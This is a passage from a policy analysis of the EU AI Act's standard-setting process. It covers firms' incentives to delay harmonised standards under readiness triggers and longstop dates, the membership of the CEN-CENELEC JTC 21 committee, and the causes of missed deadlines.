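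*v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*

A firm with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and the better technology wins. But holding out delays the standard, and the delay grows in proportion to *v*. If *W* is 3 and *L* is 2, then *v* is 0.5. With proposal qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 5% a year, a firm whose proposal has quality 0.5 would concede after nearly three years. If *W* were only 2.2, *v* would be 0.1 and the same firm would concede after about seven months.

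They also found that a neutral party who breaks the deadlock can improve the result, even without knowing which proposal is better. For example, they discuss a government agency that must choose by a deadline but will accept an industry agreement reached before then.

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; journal version 2012) tested a related theory on IETF records. In that theory, firms can win over opponents with concessions, such as technical compromises or cheap licences, so consensus takes too long only when firms have conflicting interests and concessions are costly.

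Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF committees between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was changing from a research network to a commercial one. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on a committee's mailing list that had commercial internet addresses. Committees with a higher ratio might also have had harder technical problems, so Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same process but don't become standards, so firms have little reason to fight over them. If commercial conflict causes delay, a higher ratio should slow standards more than it slows these other documents.

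Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 7.8 more days to finish a standard, relative to the comparison group. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard. Standards took a little over two years to finish on average. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within the same committee, and rose to 12.3 days with a method designed to correct for drafts that switched tracks. The effect was largest in areas close to commercial applications, where firms had more at stake in new products.

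This is good evidence that commercial conflict slows committees, though it doesn't identify anyone who stalled on purpose. Some of the extra time may also have been useful, since in Simcoe's theory a longer search can produce a better standard. The study doesn't measure whether users were worse off.

The models fit readiness triggers badly in one important respect, because their firms all want some standard but disagree about which one. Farrell and Simcoe assume that both firms prefer either proposal to no standard, because neither earns anything without one. Under a readiness trigger, a firm may prefer no standard even to its favourite text, since any text brings the duties closer.

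In Farrell and Simcoe's model, waiting costs a firm the interest on what it would get by conceding. Adding a saving of €11,600 for each month without a standard would reduce that cost, so the firm would hold out longer and delay the standard further. If the saving were larger than the interest, the firm would have no reason to concede.

Other differences could make AI committees faster. A compatibility standard often has to pick one company's technology over another's, with patents and existing products at stake. A standard on risk management mostly describes procedures, and participants can often settle a dispute by changing a sentence. Simcoe's 7.8 days therefore should not be applied to the AI Act, but the more general finding still applies. Consensus gives firms the power to delay, and they take longer to agree when more money depends on the result.

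### Wanting delay and wanting a weaker text

A firm can also save money by making the standard less demanding, and for many firms this would be worth more than delay. Suppose a less demanding standard cut the invented company's compliance costs by 30%. The company would save €120,000 at the start and then €3,000 a month. Within seven months of the duties starting, its total savings would exceed those from a one-year delay, and they would keep growing for as long as the standard lasted. A 10% cut would take about eight years to save as much as the delay, ignoring discounting.

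While a draft is strict, a firm can seek both delay and a weaker text by continuing to object. Its objections postpone the duties, and other participants may weaken the text to win its agreement. Even a firm that cares only about content can therefore use the threat of further delay as a bargaining tool.

Once a draft is weak enough to suit a firm, the firm's interest in delay conflicts with its interest in a weak standard. Further delay gives consumer groups, stricter competitors and the Commission's consultants time to strengthen the draft. A firm that cares mostly about content should now want a quick vote. So should a firm facing a fixed date, since following a lenient standard that carries a presumption of conformity is safer than arguing with an authority about the law's broad wording. But if the start date depends only on when the standard is ready, a firm launching a product in three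 months might still prefer to wait and risk a stricter text.

Pushing for a weak text can also backfire. The Commission may refuse to cite the standard and, in some cases, write common specifications itself, which could be stricter than anything the committee would have agreed to. But if the trigger depends on citation alone, a refusal postpones the duties again, so a firm that pushed for a weak text could still gain a delay.

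A dispute over content and a deliberate delay can look the same to outsiders, since both produce long lists of comments and missed deadlines. The firm's behaviour after it gets the wording it asked for is better evidence of its motive. A firm that wanted a weaker text should then help finish the standard, while one that wanted time has reason to raise another objection.

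## How does a longstop date change what delay is worth?

A longstop date limits how many months a firm can gain by slowing a standard. In the earlier notation, the duties start on *R* + *L* or on *D*, whichever comes first. If officials would otherwise judge the standard ready on day *R*, the most that further delay can add to the start date is

maximum postponement = max(0, *D* − *L* − *R*)

Once *R* reaches *D* − *L*, this is zero, and a firm that keeps stalling gains no more time.

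### The limit in the Commission's proposal

The European Commission wrote that the flexibility in its 2025 clause "should apply only for a limited time". Under that clause, firms had nothing more to gain from delay from 2 June 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The table shows how much a firm could still have gained on various dates.

| Date of decision if nobody stalls | Annex III duties start | Most that stalling could add | Annex I duties start | Most that stalling could add |
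|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2026 | 2 April 2027 | 8 months | 2 October 2027 | 10 months |
| 2 January 2027 | 2 July 2027 | 5 months | 2 January 2028 | 7 months |
| 2 April 2027 | 2 October 2027 | 2 months | 2 April 2028 | 4 months |
| 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | None | 2 June 2028 | 2 months |
| 2 August 2027 | 2 December 2027 | None | 2 August 2028 | None |

A year's delay was worth about €139,500 to the invented hiring-software company. If the decision was otherwise due on 2 January 2027, the company could have gained at most five months of delay, worth about €58,000. A €50,000 campaign to stall the decision would have left it about €8,000 ahead, but only if the campaign itself caused all five months of delay. If the decision was due on 2 April, the delay would have been worth at most about €23,000, so the same campaign would have lost money.

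The company would also have had to guess the date of the decision. If it saw a 30% chance of a decision on 2 January and otherwise expected one after 2 June, five months of delay would have been worth only about €17,000 to it on average.

In practice, the chance of an early decision based on a full set of standards was probably small, because the first standard came out only in October 2026. A firm that expected the rest to miss June 2027 anyway had no reason to slow them further. An early decision would more likely have been based on guidelines, which a standards committee does not control.

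The longstop limits how many months of delay a firm can gain, but even one month can be worth a lot because of grandfathering. Suppose the duties would otherwise start on 2 July 2027, and the company plans to launch a new product that November and sell it unchanged for three years. A five-month delay, to 2 December, would permanently exempt the product, saving €400,000 in one-off costs and €360,000 in running costs, before discounting. The longstop only reduces the number of firms in this position, because a product launched after 2 December 2027 must comply however late the standard is.

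### When firms start to want the standard

After *D* − *L*, each further month of delay only takes a month away from firms' time with the finished standard.

Suppose each lost month costs the hiring-software company €15,000 in consultants and rework. Counting from 2 January 2027, the first five months of delay earn it €58,000 in total. The next four cost it €60,000, which is more than it gained.

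A firm can't choose to delay a standard by exactly five months. If it reopens an argument in the standards committee, it may hold the text up for three months or for eleven. Three months would earn the firm about €35,000, and eleven would lose it about €32,000. If the two are equally likely, stalling is worth less than €2,000 on average. A longstop therefore discourages some stalling well before *D* − *L*, because a cautious firm has to allow for the delay lasting longer than it intended.

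The Commission's clause would also have divided firms on the same committee. Between 2 June and 2 August 2027, a maker of hiring software would have wanted the standard immediately, while a ventilator manufacturer could still have gained up to two months from further delay.

Not every firm starts to want the standard sooner at that point. A firm whose products are all exempt may not care when it arrives, and others may prefer no standard at all. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that, without a standard, providers decide for themselves what the law requires, and courts and regulators may later treat the providers' documents as the working meaning of the rule. This helps a firm with good lawyers, but it is also risky because the firm's interpretation may be rejected on review. Most firms that have to comply would probably prefer the presumption of conformity that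 a standard would bring, though a few large ones might not.

A fixed start date creates the same incentive as the final period before a longstop date. From the day the law passes, a late standard only gives firms less time to prepare, provided they believe the date will hold.

### Will the date hold?

Firms have good reason to doubt that a longstop date will hold. The AI Act originally had fixed dates, and lawmakers moved them largely because the standards were late.

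The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best to carry out once people have acted. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees there. But if people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes the better choice, and people who foresee this will build.

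A start date can fail in the same way. In 2024 it made sense for lawmakers to promise that the high-risk duties would begin in August 2026, because the promise gave firms a reason to prepare and standards bodies a reason to hurry. By late 2025 the standards were missing and many firms were not ready. Keeping the date would then have imposed high costs, so postponing it looked better despite the promise. A firm that expects this can put off preparing, and if enough firms do so, they strengthen the case for postponement without having to sabotage anything.

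Suppose the hiring-software company can let a standard slip by six months at no cost to itself. If lawmakers respond by postponing the duties for sixteen months, as they did for Annex III, the company gains about €186,000. If they hold the date, it has six months less to work with the finished standard, which costs it €90,000. By this rough calculation, letting the standard slip pays if the company thinks the chance of postponement is above about one in three, which a firm could reasonably believe after 2026.

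Parliament and the Council can amend a longstop by the same procedure as a fixed date, so what the law calls the date makes no difference to this calculation. A longstop has a modest advantage when standards are only somewhat late, because the trigger postpones the start date automatically and legislators have less reason to reopen the law. But if the standards are still missing when the longstop arrives, legislators face the same choice as they would under a fixed date.

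Moving a date is still much harder than waiting for a trigger. The Commission has to propose the change, and Parliament and the Council both have to agree. In 2026 they completed the change six days before the old deadline. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, an article from a civil-society project on digital policy, had warned that if the talks overran, authorities could technically enforce the high-risk duties in the meantime, even against conduct that a later law might excuse. A firm that had done nothing to comply therefore risked enforcement.

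The last postponement took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to the new law's entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another by late March 2027 to move the Annex III date of 2 December 2027. Yet much of the Commission's guidance is due only in August and September 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives August 2027 as the deadline for each member state to have a working regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide on a postponement before they knew whether this support was late, or pass one much faster than last time.

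There is little sign so far of a public campaign to move the dates again. A European Parliamentary Research Service timeline updated on 21 October 2026 still expected the Act to take full effect in 2028. But this is weak evidence that the dates will hold, because the Commission first proposed moving them less than nine months before the original deadline, and the new Annex III deadline is still about a year away.

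Critics have also objected to the amendment because of what the duties require. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act as overregulation and describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real", with Brussels merely buying itself time. Such criticism could still affect the dates, since a bill to lighten the duties would also give legislators a chance to postpone them.

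Lawmakers can also keep a date but apply it to fewer products. For a firm whose product drops out, this is better than any postponement. In 2026 lawmakers took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the example of a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake when a person steps into its path. They point out that manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards until the Commission adds AI requirements to the machinery regulation, but that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law.

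Ståhl and Romani also worry about the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether many AI systems in products are high-risk. The European Union rewrote that definition in the same amendment, whose recitals exclude AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation. An emergency brake should still qualify under the new wording because its purpose is to prevent injury, but they warn that any further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking.

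### Who declares readiness, and on what evidence

A longstop date is only one way to make stalling less attractive. The wording of the trigger also matters, including which event starts the countdown.

If the trigger is publication by the standards body, the committee controls the date, and so does anyone who can delay the committee. If it is citation in the Official Journal, the Commission must also approve the text. If it is a separate Commission decision, as in the 2025 proposal, the committee matters less, but firms have a reason to lobby the Commission.

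Clear criteria would limit the Commission's discretion, but strict ones could make stalling easier. If the trigger required standards on all ten subjects in the Commission's request, a firm could delay the start date by holding up just one. If any seven were enough, it would have to hold up four. Lawmakers could also start the duties subject by subject, so that a late cybersecurity standard postponed only the cybersecurity duties. Firms would then gain less from stalling, but they would have to follow several start dates, and some duties make little sense without the others.

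Stalling is riskier if guidelines alone can trigger the start date. Suppose the standard would have been ready on 2 January 2027, and the hiring-software company delays it by five months. If the Commission waits for the standard, the company gains €58,000. If the Commission goes ahead in January based on guidelines alone, the duties still start in July, but the company has five fewer months with the standard before then, which costs it €75,000. Stalling therefore pays only if the company thinks the chance of the Commission going ahead in January is below about 44%.

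But the Commission has to be willing to start the duties on guidelines alone, which would also hurt firms that had nothing to do with the delay. If firms expect the Commission to spare them, the possibility won't deter anyone from delaying the standards.

### Common specifications as a fallback

A regulator that can write the missing requirements itself is better able to limit the delay a slow committee causes. The Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act. If these counted as readiness, they would work like a second longstop, because a committee could postpone the duties only until the Commission had written them.

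Article 41's conditions make this fallback weaker than it looks. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, which already satisfies the condition on lateness. But the Commission still cannot use the fallback if a standard is likely to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period.

This last condition favours a committee that always seems close to finishing. The Commission can step in if the standards bodies refuse outright, but it has a reason to wait if they circulate a new draft every few months. A firm that wants time would therefore do better to keep the work moving slowly than to block it. Article 41 does not define "reasonable period", so the Commission could take a stricter view, but it would probably be reluctant to replace a text that was nearly settled after hundreds of pages of comments.

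Drafting the specifications also takes technical expertise, and many of the people who have it may already sit on the standards committee. The threat to use Article 41 is more believable if the Commission has a draft ready. The Commission could prepare one while the committee works, though this would duplicate some effort. It could also publish a date after which it will no longer consider a delay reasonable.

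Firms might accept or even welcome common specifications that resembled the committee's draft, but they would fear a stricter text. So besides limiting the delay, the fallback can give firms on the committee a reason to agree on a standard.

### Making the default unpleasant

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner developed a theory of such rules in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). When a contract leaves something out, the law often fills the gap with a default rule. The usual advice was to choose the rule that most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that it is sometimes better to choose a "penalty default", a rule that at least one party dislikes, which gives that party a reason to raise the matter and settle it expressly. For example, American courts will fill in a reasonable price if a sales contract omits one, but they generally refuse to enforce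 a contract that omits the quantity. Buyers and sellers can state a quantity far more easily than a court can work one out afterwards, and the harsh rule gets them to do so.

Under a plain readiness trigger, firms have no duties until the standard is ready, which rewards those that want delay. With a longstop or fixed date, the Act's broad wording applies once that date arrives, even if there is no standard. Many firms dislike that because they can't be sure what will satisfy an authority, so they have some reason to help finish the standard.

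For other firms, the broad wording may be the easier option. Just Security notes that industry participants in standards groups have incentives to keep specifications loose, and having no specification gives firms even more room. Its example of the harm this can cause is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used an algorithm to flag claims for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or an adequate level of human review, so there was no outside benchmark to force a correction. Whether the default is strict or lax thus depends partly on enforcement, because an authority that can't say what adequate accuracy means will struggle to challenge a company's claim to have achieved it.

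Under the Act, some Annex I manufacturers lose the option of self-assessment when standards and common specifications are missing, which is close to a penalty default. Most Annex III systems have no equivalent, so these Annex I manufacturers should be keener than makers of hiring software to see the standards finished. Lawmakers could strengthen the incentive by requiring outside assessment of more systems until a standard exists. Some American statutes, covered in a later section, went further with hammer provisions, which impose a strict rule after a missed deadline.

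A penalty default works only if it falls on people who can end the delay. If a standard is late because the technical problem is hard, or because consumer representatives have found a real fault, punishing firms won't produce a good text any sooner. It would also penalise small firms that have nobody on the committee. The default can also give others a reason to stall. Assessment bodies would sell more assessments while the standard was missing, and firms that had already passed one might welcome the wait their competitors faced.

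Firms are also less likely to believe that a severe default will take effect. If missing standards would force thousands of products off the market, lawmakers will probably change the law first, and firms will expect this. A moderate penalty that lawmakers are willing to enforce may therefore speed up a committee more than a drastic one.

### The case for waiting until the standards are ready

People outside the standards committees can have good reasons to want a trigger. The law firm William Fry described the Commission's clause as preventing a "compliance gap", in which companies must obey a law whose technical standards do not yet exist.

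The first reason is cost, because the European Commission estimates that changing the high-risk timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The top of that range is three times the bottom, and the Commission's earlier figures for the Act were not reliable either. According to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service, the original impact assessment put a company's maximum compliance cost at €10,000. The Commission has since accepted that several of the costs could be higher. The savings estimates also don't show how much of the saving comes from having standards and how much from complying later. Only the savings from having standards support a trigger over a later fixed date.

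The second reason is consistent enforcement. Recital 40 of the 2026 regulation says timely standards and guidance are important for reducing the risk that member states interpret and apply the rules differently. A Spanish authority might accept a hiring system's test data while a Danish one rejected it, even though both relied on the phrase "appropriate statistical properties". A company selling in both countries would have to meet the stricter reading or leave one market. Job applicants' protection would depend on where they lived.

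Missing standards can also favour large firms. A big company can pay lawyers and engineers to build its own compliance case. Just Security warns that a vague rule leaves the hardest choices to whoever has the most resources. The Parliamentary Research Service's briefing reports that SMEunited, an association of small businesses, wanted to link the start date to harmonised standards and official guidance. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also supported aligning the deadlines with the standards.

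Larger businesses were divided. According to the same briefing, the technology association CCIA Europe asked for the two fixed dates that lawmakers later adopted, while the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the duties to start a year after the harmonised standards were in place. These requests don't reveal motives, because a firm that needs a year with the standard would ask for the same clause as one that plans to delay the standard.

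A later fixed date could meet the first and third concerns if lawmakers knew when the standards would arrive, but in 2024 they guessed wrong. A trigger doesn't depend on that guess, and it lets firms know in advance how the law will treat a late standard, without waiting for a last-minute amendment. Kydland and Prescott's argument gives some support to this approach, since a rule that allows for setbacks from the start may be easier to keep than a rigid promise that lawmakers will want to break.

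But a longstop removes this protection when the standards arrive latest. Under the Commission's clause, if the standards had arrived in November 2027, a small maker of hiring software would have had about a month to use them before the duties applied. To guarantee small firms more time, lawmakers would have to set a later longstop or none at all, and each extra month would also let another firm gain another month by stalling. For the hiring-software company, moving the longstop back by six months would raise the most it could gain by about €70,000, even without any exempt products. The people whom the duties protect would also have to wait longer for them to apply.

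## Who writes the EU's AI standards, and can firms hold them up?

JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's standards, includes employees of companies that will have to follow them, alongside academics, officials and campaigners. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the committee had more than 200 registered experts by January 2025. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes among them over working methods and the rules for taking part.

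### How firms get seats, and who votes

A company gets a seat through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR. It usually pays a membership fee and then asks to join the national delegation. Each national body runs a "mirror committee" that follows JTC 21's work and agrees on the country's position.

Experts in JTC 21's five working groups do most of the drafting, and they speak for themselves and their employers. Only the national delegations vote on drafts. Heads of delegation must present the position their mirror committee agreed on, even if their own employer disagrees.

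A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias baked in* in January 2025. The report quotes an anonymous expert who saw people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting. They all turned out to have the same line manager. The report also found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations.

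Four organisations represent other interests, with EU funding and a legal right to take part but no vote. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described what each one does:

- Small Business Standards (SBS) convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on making the committee more inclusive.
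- ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group.
- ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly monitors the work.

A convenor helps decide when a draft is ready to leave the group, and so can affect how long a standard is delayed. For some of the most important AI standards, the convenor comes from SBS, a small-business organisation, rather than from a large technology company.

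But these organisations have little money for the work. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standardisation work, of which AI is only a part. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the committee's documents.

Seven Commission officials also follow JTC 21 as observers, explaining the law and commenting on drafts, but they have no vote.

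### How many members come from industry?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143 people. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people others had described as members and a few from conference pages and similar sources.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
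| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but there could easily be one. Consultants have a much stronger reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, because it can win them business.

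The missing members could change the result a lot. If the committee had exactly 200 experts, including all 143 people on the list, the list missed 57. The share from companies and consultancies could then have been as low as 39% if none of the 57 came from business, or as high as 68% if all of them did.

When Corporate Europe Observatory put its figures to the Commission, the Commission accepted that industry was still the majority. It called this "a functional feature of standards", which are technical and need industry's knowledge. It had no official figures.

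A newer survey, which JTC 21's inclusiveness task group sent to members in March 2025, suggests the opposite. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. The reply gives no exact shares or response rate, and only participants and a few officials can access the results.

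The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If some consultants described themselves as independent, the survey would have left them out of the business group, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory included them. Moving all 24 consultants out of that group would cut its share from 55% to 38%. Companies would then make up less than half of the committee in both counts. Without knowing who pays the consultants, outsiders can't tell which classification is better.

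### What smaller firms report

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), the industry-backed study behind the cost and lead-time estimates used earlier, draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that intend to comply with the high-risk standards. They included startups, larger companies and public bodies, in sectors from healthcare to defence. The study lists "an imbalance of participation and influence" in the standards committees among the main problems it found. *Making digital regulation work*, which summarises the study, reports that large multinationals, often from outside Europe, dominate the committees and that small firms have much less influence.

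These interviews with 23 organisations show how the process looks to firms with few staff to spare, but they can't establish what share of the seats anyone holds. The study's writers also have interests in the area. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, while Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute.

If the interviewees are right, the imbalance could slow the standards even if no large firm wants a delay. Small firms tend to depend most on a finished standard, so if they are mostly absent, the committee lacks many of the people with the strongest reason to finish quickly.

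### Where a text can get stuck

A standard has to pass several decisions before it gives anyone a presumption of conformity, and different people control each one.

| Step | Who decides whether the text moves on | What a single firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The working group's convenor, with the group's agreement | Comment, keep objecting, or stop contributing |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, by vote | Comment through a national body and try to influence its vote |
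| Formal vote, if there is one | National bodies, by vote | Try to influence a national body's vote |
| Assessment | The Commission | Lobby |
| Citation | The Commission | Lobby |

A firm has the most direct power during drafting, when its expert can propose text and object to other people's. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies with an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, which gives them influence over the content but can also save the group months.

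The group also depends on very few people. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty members follow the work and at most five write the standards. If an employer reassigns one of those five, drafting slows down, whatever the reason.

Any interested party can send comments through a national body at the enquiry, so a firm doesn't need a seat on JTC 21 to object. A multinational could submit the same objection in several countries, and the committee would have to deal with each copy.

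Blocking the vote is harder. The firm would first have to win over a mirror committee, which companies are well placed to do in some countries. Kroet, in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports that corporate interests are represented by 56% of the experts on France's AI committee, 50% on the UK's and 58% on the Netherlands'. (The UK's national body still takes part in European standards despite Brexit.) But mirror committees also work by consensus, so a firm may be able to prevent a "yes" without securing a "no". Even a "no" from one country would not normally defeat a draft, since approval doesn't require unanimity.

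According to Nannini and colleagues, the emergency measures of October 2025 mean that six of the most delayed drafts can go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. This gives firms one fewer vote to try to influence on those standards.

The Commission has the strongest power over a finished text. Outside consultants often assess standards, as Bisconti and Galisai describe, but the Commission decided to assess the AI Act's standards with its own staff. The consultancy EY had assessed earlier standards for the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that EY works for several industry players and takes part in JTC 21, and the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards.

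In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts as a trial run. They used a checklist that covers, for example, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. They found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fit together. The Commission now assesses the standards before the enquiry, so the drafters can learn of faults before the national bodies vote. If the Commission still finds a standard inadequate, it can refuse to cite it, and the national bodies cannot overrule that decision by vote.

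Governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. The presumption of conformity has already begun by then, so an objection could take it away but not delay its start.

The Commission can also bypass a slow committee by writing its own common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and that it might fill gaps with guidance in the meantime. So a firm holding up a draft at that time had little reason to fear that the Commission would soon replace it with a stricter text.

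### Waiting for the international committee

JTC 21 also depends on a committee it doesn't control, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which writes AI standards for ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. SC 42 is further ahead. Kilian and colleagues counted 34 published SC 42 standards in February 2025, compared with 10 from JTC 21.

National bodies from around the world take part in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. People who had worked in both committees said large technology companies were even more dominant in SC 42. There are no recent membership figures to check this against. The four European organisations for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment have no automatic right to attend its meetings.

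European standards bodies are supposed to give priority to international work where it meets European needs. This can save time when JTC 21 adopts a finished text instead of writing one. More than a third of the standards it was developing in autumn 2024 closely resembled international ones. But if JTC 21 develops a text jointly with SC 42, the international committee, the European version has to wait for the international one, and many SC 42 members have no stake in the AI Act's timetable. Nannini and colleagues list two supporting drafts with joint European and international numbers, one on logging and one on evaluating language systems.

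An international text can also cause delay after it is finished, if experts disagree about whether it suits European law. SC 42 had already produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use it for the AI Act's quality management requirement. The Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also the European editor. Other experts objected that the standard covers a company's processes, while the Act regulates products. The experts eventually agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

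The Commission later ruled the international standard unsuitable, partly because its concept of "risk" differs from the AI Act's. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a bank whose lending software rejected too many women could treat that mainly as a risk to the bank, whereas the AI Act is concerned with the risk to the women. Davis and Schmidt (2025) report in *Standardised bias?* that the Commission also tried, in its revised draft request of January 2025, to stop JTC 21 from adopting ISO material uncritically.

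Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of causing such delays on purpose, which the next section examines. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is poor evidence of this. The companies were pushing for a text that already existed, and if they had won at the start, Europe might have had its quality management standard much sooner. They more likely wanted a familiar, less demanding standard than no standard at all.

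### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the public to see JTC 21's minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September into how the Commission ensures that the standard-setting process is transparent, inclusive and accountable.

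The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, and that the second ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

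The Commission also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. That is a fair reason not to ban such companies, but a much weaker reason not to name them.

Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it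 reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

The inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, so its finding doesn't show whether firms stalled. The inquiry's suggestions could be more useful here if they lead to the release of records showing who objected to what.

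### From holding a seat to causing a delay

Membership figures show who could slow a draft from inside the committee. They are a poor measure of each group's power, because under consensus one persistent expert can hold up a text whether business has 10% of the seats or 60%.

Having more experts still helps a firm in one way, because a convenor has to judge whether an objection comes from an important part of the interests concerned or from one stubborn participant. If seven experts from seven countries raise the same point, it looks like broad opposition, even if they all work for one company. To recognize this, the convenor needs to know who employs each expert, which an overall percentage doesn't show.

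The figures also combine firms with opposite interests in the start date. Corporate Europe Observatory's business group includes consultants and a testing company, DEKRA, alongside companies that will have to comply with the duties. Even the presence of four Microsoft employees doesn't show that Microsoft wants a delay.

Another reason for caution is that Corporate Europe Observatory published its count in January 2025, ten months before the Commission proposed the readiness trigger. The people on its list joined a committee whose standards were meant to support duties with fixed start dates, so they can't have taken their seats to exploit the trigger. They could have changed their behaviour after the proposal, but the count is too early to show whether they did.

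The committee's own records would be better evidence. Dated comments that name each commenter's employer would show whether firms raised new objections after getting the wording they had asked for, and whether they objected more after the Commission proposed linking the start date to readiness. JTC 21 keeps minutes that name those present, but only on its closed platform. Even complete minutes would not show whether a company had quietly moved its best engineer to other work.

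## Why were the EU's AI standards late?

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that work on the AI Act's standards was running significantly late. This was seven months before the first deadline and fourteen months before the Commission proposed its readiness trigger, so the trigger can't have caused the original delay. The actual cause is less clear, as is whether the prospect of a postponement slowed the work later.

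### Two missed deadlines

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards on ten subjects by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The final text of the AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and sets a new deadline of 31 August |
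| August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming to finish by the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the readiness trigger |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard, on quality management |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal |

The second deadline was hardly realistic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a deadline of 31 August for every standard, 69 days later. It also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could have arrived about a week before the standards were due.

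Everyone involved had reason to know that the August deadline was unrealistic. In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC had already said that "the work will extend into 2026", as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The missed deadline is therefore poor evidence of how hard anyone worked that summer.

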